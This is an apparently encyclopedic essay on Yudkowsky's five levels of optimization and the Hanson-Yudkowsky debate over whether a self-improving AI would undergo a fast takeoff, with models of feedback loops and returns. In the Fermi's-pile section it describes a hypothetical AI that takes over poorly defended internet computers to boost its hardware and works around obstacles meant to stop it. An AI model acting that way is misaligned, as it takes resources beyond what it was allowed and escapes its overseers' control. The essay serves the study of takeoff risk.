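# Yudkowsky's Five Levels of Optimization and the Argument for a Fast AI Takeoff

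## Optimization and the five levels

Eliezer Yudkowsky's five levels of optimization are a way of sorting the causes behind a solved problem, from the process that built the solver's mind down to the problem itself. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, set them out in late 2008 as part of an argument that an AI able to rewrite its own cognition would either stall or shoot past human ability within weeks or hours. His opponent, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought it unlikely that any single system would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson said he best understood a different scenario, in which companies copy human brains into software and many competing owners of these copies transform the economy.

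Hanson and Yudkowsky held their AI-foom debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, then debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, wiki page). In 2013 MIRI published the posts as an ebook, adding a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky (MIRI, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!*, 2013). The ebook has minor updates and corrections, and some titles are new (Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). For example, Yudkowsky's June 2008 post "Optimization and the Singularity" became "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

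### Hitting small targets

That June post relies on the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky's example is a car. Randomly rearranging its parts, or its atoms, would almost certainly produce something useless for travel, worse even than a wheeled cart. A working car is extremely improbable among all those possible arrangements, so a process that regularly produces cars must be the reason such an improbable result keeps occurring. The space can consist of possible designs, as in invention, or possible futures, as in planning.

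Natural selection and human designers both fit the definition. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that in 2002 he still thought in terms of a contrast between evolution and intelligence. He then began a science-fiction story about a purely physical effect that narrows the range of possible outcomes without a mind or heredity. This gave him a third case, and he generalized from the three.

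In a comment on that post, a reader called Roko objected that plenty of minds do not maximize anything. Roko's example was a universe with two states, A and B, and a program that alternates between them forever. Another reader replied that the program maximizes a function worth 1 if the states alternate and 0 otherwise. Roko answered that if the function can range over whole histories, every agent trivially maximizes something. I think Roko is right, so the definition needs to limit what the function can range over.

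A process counts as optimization only if someone can name its target before looking at what it produced. Designing a car meets this condition because people want to travel whether or not cars exist. Natural selection also meets it, because a biologist can specify efficient replication in advance. Yudkowsky describes the optimization label as an approximation, because neither evolution nor any human has consistent preferences.

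The June post has only two levels. The meta level is the process that optimizes, and the object level is whatever that process works on. Before humans, the meta level was natural selection, and the object level included dinosaurs, butterflies and cats. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it. Its brain learns, but what it learns is lost when the cat dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither species could figure out how to build what the other builds. Human brains differ because people can invent an enormous range of things and pass on their skills through language and writing, so the results accumulate.

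In both cases the optimizer stays almost the same. Selection produced better amoebas without any change to the selection cycle, and engineers today work with the same prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls this a protected meta level. He compares it to someone leaping on unchanging legs from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones.

Yudkowsky thinks the exceptions mark the great epochs. He counts cells, DNA, and sex, which added recombination to the selection cycle. Among human developments he names writing and science, though he considers their effect on the brain shallow. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, did not become a perfect Bayesian reasoner, because that would have required rewriting the brain, which nobody knew how to do.

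### What sets the speed

By November Yudkowsky wanted to explain why optimizers speed up at some times but not others. In posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he says an optimizer's speed depends on slope, resources and efficiency. Optimization slope is the number and quality of improvements within reach of the current design. Resources are what the process uses to search, such as computing power or the number of animals in a breeding population. Efficiency is how much search a given amount of resources yields, and it depends on how the optimizer works.

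Suppose a mutation lets a species get more food from the same land. The change is on the object level, but it also affects the meta level, because the population grows, more mutations occur in each generation, and a useful one turns up sooner. Yudkowsky, who said he was eyeballing it, guessed that if the benefits of good mutations follow an exponential distribution, the speed of evolution should rise with the logarithm of population until the population covers every nearby possibility.

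The guess checks out in the simplest case, where each round keeps only the best of *n* random draws. With an average benefit of 1, the expected best draw is

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n \approx \ln n + 0.58.$$

A thousand draws give about 7.5 and two thousand give about 8.2, so doubling the population raises the speed at any one moment by about 9 percent. Over time, a population of constant size still makes linear progress as long as good designs still have better neighbors.

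Progress can also come in bursts while the optimizer runs at a constant rate, as in a cascade, where one improvement opens the way to the next. Yudkowsky guesses, without claiming authority, that when human ancestors modeled other members of their group, they got better at modeling themselves, which helped make language possible. Language would then have brought politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals. His historical example is farming, which led to settled, repeatable trade, then to debt records, and then to writing.

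An insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. To show how evolution differs, Yudkowsky tells a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover nearly everything in their environment, so general addition would no longer give them an advantage and never evolves. The nearest thing to an insight in biology may be the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery, which could build far more kinds of protein than cells needed when it first appeared.

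Hanson accepted the idea but questioned how much it mattered. He replied that insights vary enormously in scope, probably following something like a power law, with many narrow insights and a few broad ones. The narrow ones help only while their subject matters. If he is right, the typical insight gives its owner little advantage, and a theory of sudden jumps has to depend on the rare broad ones.

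### The five levels

Yudkowsky published the longer list on 25 November 2008, in reply to a question from Hanson. Douglas Engelbart's team had built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s, explicitly aiming to use tools to make better tools, and Hanson asked why the team had not raced ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that a mouse makes its user a little more productive but does not change the user's brain. He wrote that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

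He restated the list on 1 December, this time with entries for AI. From top to bottom, Hanson and Yudkowsky give the levels as follows:

1. The metacognitive level is the optimization that builds the mind. For humans this is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers or, after some point, the AI itself.
2. The cognitive level is the work of the mind's own algorithms. In humans these run in neural circuitry, use a great deal of computing power and are mostly opaque to their owner. People know what they see without knowing how the visual cortex works.
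3. The metaknowledge level consists of discoveries about how to discover. Science is the standard example and mathematics another.
4. The knowledge level is what the mind knows about the world, such as how gravity works or how much weight steel can bear.
5. The object level is the particular problem at hand, such as building a bridge.

Writing a chess program involves all five levels. The program itself is the object level. To write it, the programmer uses knowledge of chess and of search trees, which are branching diagrams of possible moves and replies. Metaknowledge about how to approach programming problems guides the use of that knowledge. The programmer's neural circuitry processes all of it, and natural selection produced the genetic rules by which that circuitry wires itself.

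An AI given the same task, if it were more sophisticated than any that existed in 2008, would also apply knowledge, metaknowledge and cognitive algorithms. At the top level, the programmers who wrote the AI would take the place of natural selection. Writing the AI was their object-level problem, so their bottom level is the AI's top level. If the AI's task is to improve its own algorithms, its object level and its metacognitive level are the same.

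Yudkowsky calls the list a causal tree, with the metacognitive level at the root. The effects branch out from there. Natural selection produced one kind of brain, that brain came up with many methods, each method yielded many facts, and engineers can use a single fact about steel in thousands of bridges. A change near the root therefore affects every level that depends on it, while an improvement to one bridge may affect only the people who cross it.

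Yudkowsky claimed that changes closer to the root "have greater impacts", but four days earlier he had written that some object-level innovations are huge, and had denied believing that an innovation matters in proportion to how "meta" it is. These views are compatible if the tree describes how far a change can reach and slope describes how much it yields there. Hanson similarly allowed that meta-level innovations may be bigger on average, and pointed out that the amount of new search space an innovation opens also helps to predict its effect.

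### The level nobody sees

Of the five, Yudkowsky thinks people most underrate the cognitive level, and he traces much of the failure of early AI to that mistake. Introspection reveals knowledge and metaknowledge, so people credit their successes to those. He had made the point about introspection before: Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, observed that a person can remember a birthday party but cannot remember the hippocampus encoding the memory. (The five levels in that paper are code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, which are layers inside a single mind, whereas the 2008 levels run from the mind's maker to the problem it solves.)

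Yudkowsky argues that because human brains are all built to much the same plan, we have to compare humans with another species to see what the circuitry contributes. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment accomplishes nothing. He sees the same lesson in the AI programs of earlier decades, into which researchers typed facts as networks of linked words. Without algorithms to use them, he says, the facts were like a tape recorder playing back human speech.

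Metaknowledge is useless without the right cognition, as the chimpanzee example shows, but this does not mean that cognition accounts for most of what people achieve. By Yudkowsky's own estimate, human intelligence has stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand years, while people went from stone tools to spacecraft. Differences in metaknowledge, knowledge and resources must account for nearly all of that change, even if chimpanzees could not have produced any of it.

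### History as a chain of accumulation

Yudkowsky uses the levels to describe the whole past as a chain in which each level accumulates from the work of those above it. He writes it as a series of integrals, that is, running totals over time. With *C* for cognition, *M* for metaknowledge, *K* for knowledge and *S* for the solutions people have actually built, his verbal formulas come to roughly this:

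$$C=\int(\text{natural selection})\,dt,\qquad M=\int C\,dt,$$

$$K=\int (C+M)(K)\,dt,\qquad S=\int (C+M+K)(S)\,dt.$$

The expression $(C+M)(K)$ stands for cognition and metaknowledge acting on existing knowledge. Natural selection runs at a roughly constant rate. Cognition increased over a few hundred million years and has stayed flat for the last ten thousand. Metaknowledge includes science and professional specialization, and can also build on itself. None of the quantities has a unit, so the formulas are a sketch of how the quantities depend on each other.

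The sketch explains why the levels grew at different rates. A constant input adds the same amount each year, so steady selection should improve brains linearly. Yudkowsky says the actual record was linear or mildly accelerating, and suggests that any acceleration came from adaptations making more adaptations possible, since having more brain genes gives mutations more chances to produce new ones.

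Knowledge behaves differently because *K* appears on both sides of its formula. If constant brains added a fixed amount of knowledge each year, knowledge would grow linearly too. If what they add is proportional to what people already know, then $dK/dt = cK$, and the solution, $K = K_0e^{ct}$, is exponential, even though the brains don't improve. In the terms of the November posts, the slope gets steeper as the climber goes up. New metaknowledge can then raise the growth rate *c*, which is how Yudkowsky gets from exponential growth to growth slightly faster than exponential.

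Yudkowsky soon questioned his description of knowledge as exponential. In a postscript to the December post, he wrote that he had repeated a stock idea from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time, and each doubling adds as much as all of earlier history. Yudkowsky was not sure it made sense to say that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all the time before. He was willing to believe that people had produced as many goods since 1938 as in all the time before, and he thought humanity had surely learned more since 1500 than in all the centuries before.

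The answer depends on what one counts. Yudkowsky thought productivity per worker had probably grown exponentially, and he would not have been surprised to find that the number of journal articles had too, but neither measures how much people understand. A week earlier, he had raised the same problem when he remarked that discoveries are too different from one another to measure in a common unit. The case for exponential growth is stronger at the object level, where people reinvest physical output and economists can count it. The least certain part of the chain is therefore the middle, which connects brains to their products.

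### Where the boundaries fall

Yudkowsky calls the boundaries between the levels "semi-arbitrary", and his examples support this. He writes that it is a matter of taste whether the first cells changed the process of evolution or only gave it richer territory to search. When he comes to DNA, he jokes that his abstractions are already breaking down.

Readers of the December post questioned Yudkowsky's distinction between cognition and knowledge. One pointed out that the great insight behind the digital computer is that programs are data. The same reader added that people blur the line too, since they can often turn an observation into a skill by copying what they saw someone do. Cognition and knowledge might then be two ways of looking at the same thing. Yudkowsky had already partly conceded this in the post, where he wrote that in an AI the line between knowing how and knowing that is blurred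 in theory, though in practice one can often tell an algorithm from its content.

Another reader disputed the idea that human cognition stays constant. Brains grow new cells in the hippocampus throughout life, and in people who are born blind and learn braille, the areas devoted to the fingers expand. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the brain's rules for adapting are constant, whatever connections they produce. The reader then asked how anyone knew that the rules stay constant. Neuroscience had no full account of these rules, so Yudkowsky's reply rests more on the slowness of genetic change than on direct observation.

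A rough practical test for telling knowledge from cognition in humans, also raised in the comments, is that people can copy knowledge from one another but not cognition. A teacher can pass on the rules of chess or the scientific method, but not a better visual cortex. The test fails for an AI because its developers can copy its algorithms as easily as its facts. In an AI, the two levels still differ in how widely a change affects performance. A new fact about chess openings improves the AI's chess, while a better way of storing and retrieving memories improves its work on every problem that uses memory, including the design of its next memory system.

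## What happens when an AI rewrites its own cognition

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI works on this like any other object-level problem, using its existing knowledge, metaknowledge and cognitive algorithms. But it stores its own memories with the algorithm it is trying to improve on, so if it succeeds, it can install the new one in itself and start the next problem with a better memory. The AI's object level has become its metacognitive level. Yudkowsky calls this recursion, or closing the loop.

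The argument he builds on it has five steps:

1. In all of history so far, the top of the chain held still, first as natural selection and then as the human brain.
2. Even so, progress held steady or sped up, both in the evolution of brains and in technology.
3. An AI that can rewrite its cognitive algorithms removes the fixed top, because its output at the bottom of the chain changes the speed of the whole chain.
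4. Such a loop should either peter out, if improvements fail to lead to further improvements, or run away.
5. Moderate growth would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, and Yudkowsky sees no sign of this in the historical record.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI past the threshold will undergo a hard takeoff, or "FOOM", rising from modest to vastly superhuman ability in weeks or hours. In a soft takeoff, the rise would be gradual enough for people to follow and respond.

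Yudkowsky expected this to start only some time after an AI could edit its own code. He thought a new AI left to improve itself would stall almost at once, so programmers would have to push it along without help from recursion. He expected the sharpest break when the AI could do AI theory as researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

Readers of the post questioned the memory example. Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked what "better" meant, since a new algorithm might store memories well but retrieve them badly. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know which of its other tasks depend on memory and could judge the algorithm by how it affected them. Another reader, Drucker, doubted that anyone could swap out parts of a tangled system and have it still work. Yudkowsky replied that plenty of software allows modular upgrades, but conceded that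 a poorly written AI might be that tangled and would probably stay inert. So the argument requires an AI that can understand how its parts work as well as edit them.

### Whether humanity already does this

A common objection was that humanity already improves itself. Farming, for example, supported more people, some of whom could become full-time inventors. Yudkowsky replied that inventing science does not rewrite anyone's neural circuitry. He thought people had to accept that farming and an AI editing its own source code are different before arguing about whether they would behave alike.

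Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. He wrote that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they previously had to accept, and that each one opens more ways to grow everything else. This could raise the rate of growth, though such increases had been very rare. Hanson thought the real issue was how closely an AI redesigning itself resembles those earlier cases. Yudkowsky thought that ignoring the new feedback loop and extending the old trends was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

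Two days later Hanson gave a more general reason for caution. He argued that new abstractions are easy to invent, so people should trust the ones that have already proved useful on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions tested before it. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

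Tim Tyler, a reader, argued that the loop was ancient, since brains had been shaping later brains for millions of years through the choice of mates. Yudkowsky called this silly because a cavewoman would have to fall in love with a man because she foresaw that his slightly mutated visual cortex, useless in itself, would make later mutations useful. Tyler's other example, computers that help to design the next computers, is harder to dismiss, since Yudkowsky had written a few days earlier that some uses of computers to improve computers came close to a repeatable cycle. Recursion therefore comes in degrees, and the important question is how much of the work of improvement goes through the loop.

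### Fermi's pile

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky borrows a measure for this from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which escape while others split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago finished the fifty-seventh layer of a pile of uranium and graphite. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57, so the team had inserted rods coated with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Fermi had the last rod pulled out in small steps. After each step the neutron count rose and leveled off, until in mid-afternoon it kept climbing. He let the pile run for 28 minutes, with the count doubling every two minutes, although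 *k* was only 1.0006.

One fission leads on average to *k* fissions in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

$$1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

If each fission in the pile causes an average of *k* = 0.9994 further fissions, a single fission leads to about 1,700 in total before the chain ends. At *k* = 1.0006, the total grows without limit. Someone who knew only that 56 layers were safe could not have predicted that adding the 57th would make the reaction self-sustaining.

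For an AI, *k* is the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. Yudkowsky calls the analogy with a nuclear chain reaction inexact because a programmer cannot repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code. Since each improvement must be new, *k* is at best an average over many different ones. He later added that a rational agent looks for ways around obstacles, unlike uranium, which does not try to push the cadmium rods back out.

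Adding uranium raises *k*, and Yudkowsky thinks adding hardware could do the same for an AI. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a bigger cluster. Each later improvement now applies to far more hardware and is more likely to lead to others. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI improve only ten times faster. That would cut the fifty years to five, so a takeoff within weeks would still depend on the extra hardware pushing *k* above 1.

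### Three loops that died out

Yudkowsky discusses three real or possible loops in which *k* stayed below 1. One involves an optimizing compiler, which translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster without changing what it does. A programmer can run the compiler on its own source code, but this produces a faster compiler that makes exactly the same changes as before, so a second pass achieves nothing.

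Yudkowsky notes an exception for a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every possible speedup. A faster version of that compiler will find more speedups. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 percent faster and, unrealistically, that the gain is proportional to how much the compiler searches. The second pass then brings the total gain to 24 percent and the third to 24.8. Each pass adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so *k* is 0.2 and the total never goes above 25 percent.

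Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, went much further. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to design fleets for the war game Traveller, and became champion without having played a human before. It also had rules for proposing new rules, and these could apply to any rule, including themselves. For example, it went from the rule "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than humans or natural selection. Still, its progress stalled, even though Lenat helped it prune its rules.

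Yudkowsky's explanation is that EURISKO lacked insight. It changed itself either blindly or by following simple procedures, so it searched the space of possible rules very slowly. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory, which led him to build Cyc, a large collection of hand-coded common-sense knowledge. Hanson found this theory quite plausible and asked what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his earlier posts. A reader offered a third explanation, that EURISKO never stopped on its own and Lenat got bored of supervising it. Because the cause is disputed, the case only weakly supports the importance of insight. But on every account the program needed a person to keep it going, which suggests that a program can rewrite its own rules for self-improvement and still have *k* below 1.

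Engelbart's tools closed only a small part of the self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky imagines that Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, so the real gain would be 2 percent. The hard part of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, and a word processor doesn't help with that.

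Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that office workers with modern computers were only 10 percent more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky said he cared about the part of the improvement that goes into making better tools, and office work contributes little to that. He added that any one team gets most of its technology from outside. For example, if a team produced 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work would speed up that progress by only 0.5 percent. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that writes its own software and buys its chips.

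### From a bond to an equation

Yudkowsky uses a bond that pays $10 a year to show how closing the loop affects growth. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the growth compounds. For a $100 bond, the first owner has received $300 after thirty years, while the second has earned about $1,645.

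Yudkowsky expresses the change by replacing an equation of the form $y=f(t)$ with one of the form $dy/dt=f(y)$. For the bond this gives

$$y=mt\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{dy}{dt}=my,\qquad\text{with the solution } y=e^{mt}.$$

The total in the first equation depends only on elapsed time, while the second equation makes the growth rate depend on the current total. Because *f* gives a total in the first and a rate in the second, the second does not follow from the first, and the replacement is a rule of thumb.

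Yudkowsky did not believe that solving equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI. Real progress would include sudden jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and a feedback loop would magnify even small irregularities. He therefore made only qualitative predictions. He used the equations to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue once AI introduced a feedback loop that the past had lacked.

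### Flatline or blow up

His main prediction was that a chain of levels looped back on itself "should either flatline or blow up". Simple illustrative equations, which are not Yudkowsky's, can test whether the loop is enough to guarantee this. Let *y* be the system's current level of capability, starting at 1, and let it grow at the rate $dy/dt=y^a$. The exponent *a* describes the returns to capability. A system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast when *a* is 1, less than twice as fast when *a* is smaller, and more than twice as fast when *a* is larger.

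| *a* | Solution | *y* at *t* = 1 | *y* at *t* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $(1+t/2)^2$ | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| 1 | $e^t$ | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | $1/(1-t/2)^2$ | 4 | 400 |

All three are closed loops, and none of them flatlines. The third becomes infinite at *t* = 2, while the other two grow forever without becoming infinite at any finite time. A middle course between flatlining and becoming infinite doesn't require an exact exponent, since any value of *a* between 0 and 1 gives growth that keeps speeding up but stays slower than exponential.

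A chain of levels behaves in a similar way. Suppose the top level is constant and each of the four lower levels adds up the output of the one above. Cognition then grows as $t$, metaknowledge as $t^2/2$, knowledge as $t^3/6$ and the object level as $t^4/24$. If the object level replaces the constant top level, growth at every level settles into a multiple of $e^t$. This is much faster, but Yudkowsky also attributes exponential growth to human technology, which has no closed loop. His conclusion therefore needs a further premise about how returns change as the system improves.

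Yudkowsky could accept all this and still expect an explosion, because the equations don't specify the unit of time. His claim was about how progress would look to humans, and growth of $e^t$ would look gradual to them if *t* were measured in decades but explosive if it were measured in hours. He argued separately that a 2-gigahertz processor performs about $10^{15}$ serial operations in a week and $10^{19}$ in a century. He thought the number needed to reach superintelligence was unlikely to fall within that fairly small range, so he expected the process to take either less than a week or more than a century. Hanson was not persuaded. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the speed could be almost anything, but the loop starts with human researchers working at human speed, so a starting pace between those extremes is more likely than he allows.

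*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the explosive end of the range. Ord shows that if capability $A$ grows at a rate of $A\log A$, it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. He also accounts for the time each trip around the loop takes, since someone or something has to design and train the next system. If every trip takes at least a day, only finitely many fit into a year, and finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

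Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if each trip around the improvement loop is shorter than the last. Yudkowsky's naive extrapolation of Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, follows this pattern. If the researchers run on the computers they are improving, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Ord thinks the time per trip will reach some minimum in practice. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into fast exponential growth and then level off near a ceiling.

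Neither author expects literal infinity, and Ord does not treat slower growth as safe. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress. For AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion needs returns above 1, and it occurs in 49 percent of the paper's simulations.

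### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Phil Goetz, another reader of the December post, challenged the missing premise, arguing that knowledge compounds only while it keeps spreading into new fields. People who keep working on a single problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get logarithmic returns, so they need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. An AI that keeps studying how to improve itself would be in the same position.

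As another illustration of how strong the effect could be, suppose an AI's capability *y* is the logarithm of all the research it has done, and it does research at a speed equal to *y*. Then $dy/dt=ye^{-y}$. At *y* = 10, progress is about 800 times slower than at *y* = 1, which is effectively a flatline.

Yudkowsky asked Goetz what could plausibly slow the process other than a law of diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. He accepted that bureaucracy slows human economies, but blamed this on human stupidity and conflicting incentives, which he said an AI would not share. Goetz answered that diminishing returns are powerful and that nobody can judge them by intuition. He was willing to consider the claim that an explosion was probable, but wanted to see equations with specific numbers if Yudkowsky was going to call it almost inevitable.

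Chess offers some evidence for both sides. With a fixed program, exponentially more computing power brings only a linear gain in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Yudkowsky also reports that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Better algorithms produced a stronger player with about a fifth of the computing power, and a self-improving AI would be changing its algorithms. Human programmers made those improvements, however, so chess does not show how quickly an AI would find them. Whether the returns are logarithmic also depends on the scale. Ord points out that Elo is itself the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, so the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential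 on another.

In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report reprinted in the ebook. The title refers to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky now called the central issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can spend its thinking on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the question is how much additional thinking each of these brings in return. He described three possible answers:

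- If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". An AI that puts in an amount of work *w* gains only log *w*, and reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, and reinvestment raises it to just 6.915. People could build an artificial John von Neumann, but it would not be worth the cost.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". AIs gradually take over more of the world's thinking and economic growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Hanson's forecast of a world economy that doubles every month to every year belongs here.
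- If *k* is well above 1 and reinvestment is fast, the result is an "intelligence explosion". One AI rewrites its software or gets hold of existing servers, and is far ahead before anyone needs to build a new chip factory.

Fermi's pile illustrates why the speed of reinvestment matters. About 0.6 percent of its neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could not grow until they arrived. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, a software change resembles an immediate neutron, and a new chip factory resembles a late one. Ord later made the length of this delay central to his analysis.

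The 2013 report is more open than the 2008 posts. It presents an argument for the middle case, which Yudkowsky had earlier called an extremely narrow keyhole, although he still expected an AI's growth to rise sharply above the human curve. He also stopped looking for one law to cover chess programs, chip factories and scientific papers, and proposed modeling the causes behind each curve and stating which historical observations would refute the models.

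Yudkowsky gave an example from a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, whose graph showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil told him that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards, because the trend depends on how hard chips are to improve and how fast the engineers think. Engineers who thought a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he saw no reason why they should still need 18 months to double the speed of a chip.

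## What evolution and human history show

When critics said that diminishing returns would slow a self-improving AI, Yudkowsky answered that history had nearly ruled this out. He argued that changes nearer the root of the causal tree have had larger effects, so a change to the root would have the largest effect. He also claimed that natural selection met no diminishing returns on its way to the human brain.

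### Hanson's test

Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, tested the first claim when Yudkowsky had published only the two-level version of his theory. He read the theory as a ranking of what makes capability grow faster, and measured capability by population and resource use:

1. The largest jumps come from a new dominant optimizer, such as natural selection, human brains with culture or, in future, a full AI.
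2. Much smaller jumps come from improvements to an existing optimizer, such as cells and sex in biology, or writing and science among humans.
3. The smallest come from object-level innovations that open the way for others.

For biology, Hanson took five dramatic events from the fossil record, running from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five belong to the second tier and none to the first. The arrival of human culture is hardly noticeable compared with them. Because the fossil record is poor, he concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking. The test is also weak because nothing was reproducing before natural selection began, so there is no earlier growth rate to compare.

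Hanson expected a clearer answer from recent history. In a post quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he dates the last three big accelerations, which came with humans, farming and industry, to about 2 million, 10,000 and 200 years ago. He judged the three increases in growth rate to be similar in size, whereas the ranking implies that the first was far larger. He also read the ranking as attributing farming to writing and industry to scientific thinking.

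He thought both causes were wrong. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. He found it more plausible that people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place instead of wandering. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places but achieved little by itself. He guessed that industry needed networks of science-like specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

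Hanson argued that if being more meta makes an innovation only slightly stronger, an AI could gain the ability to change its own meta level without the wisdom to change it usefully, and gaining that ability might not be very dramatic.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into him, and that it had not occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. He then sketched how it would fit his account. The discovery that sowing seeds produces plants didn't change how people thought, but farming supported perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Even if poor nutrition made each person think slightly worse, together they might discover more. Writing came later, in the cities that surplus crops made possible, so he agreed with Hanson on the order of events. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a future meta-level change would cause a speed-up if such changes had not caused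 the past ones.

### Better designs and bigger populations

In a fuller reply in November, Yudkowsky said he wanted to know how fast designs improve, and that population and output were poor guides to this. For example, a new kind of wolf that was 20 percent better at hunting but used 10 percent more energy a day would replace the old kind, yet the same supply of rabbits would feed about 9 percent fewer wolves. Better weapons may also leave the population unchanged or reduce it.

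Yudkowsky would look instead at how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change. Sex should speed this up, and should also raise the amount of genetic information a species can maintain against harmful mutations. Both effects are hard to detect in fossils. He did not try to say whether sex should produce more species or fewer, since it speeds up adaptation but also keeps a population's genes mixed together. Complexity is also hard to measure. He borrowed an example from the biologist George Williams, who pointed out that the "simple" liver fluke goes through a series of different bodies in water, snails, grass and sheep, a far more complicated life cycle than a frog's.

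He then went through Hanson's five events, adding DNA:

| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Mainly a richer range of designs, because a boundary lets chemicals keep the fruits of their own work |
| DNA | Not on Hanson's list | A new range of designs, because a molecule's shape no longer has to serve for copying too; more accurate copying also changes selection directly |
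| Chains of simple cells | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sex | 1.1 | The standard example of a meta-level change |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 | A huge new range of designs, because cells with the same genes can specialize; selection works as before |

Cells and DNA are the borderline cases. He thought that anyone who counts sex as a meta-level change should count cells too.

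On this reading, most of the record consists of one design making others possible. Yudkowsky argued that meta-level changes are rare because evolution cannot plan. A change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations from now dies out unless it also helps its carriers within about two. He thought little happened on the meta level between the first sexual animals and humans, although brains improved a great deal.

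Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky said that depended on how precise a prediction the abstractions had to support. Predicting a doubling time would require a close fit to the data, but he thought it was easy to judge whether growth would fall into the narrow range that permits a soft takeoff. That judgment is easy only if the range really is narrow, and a closed loop with ordinary returns can fall inside it.

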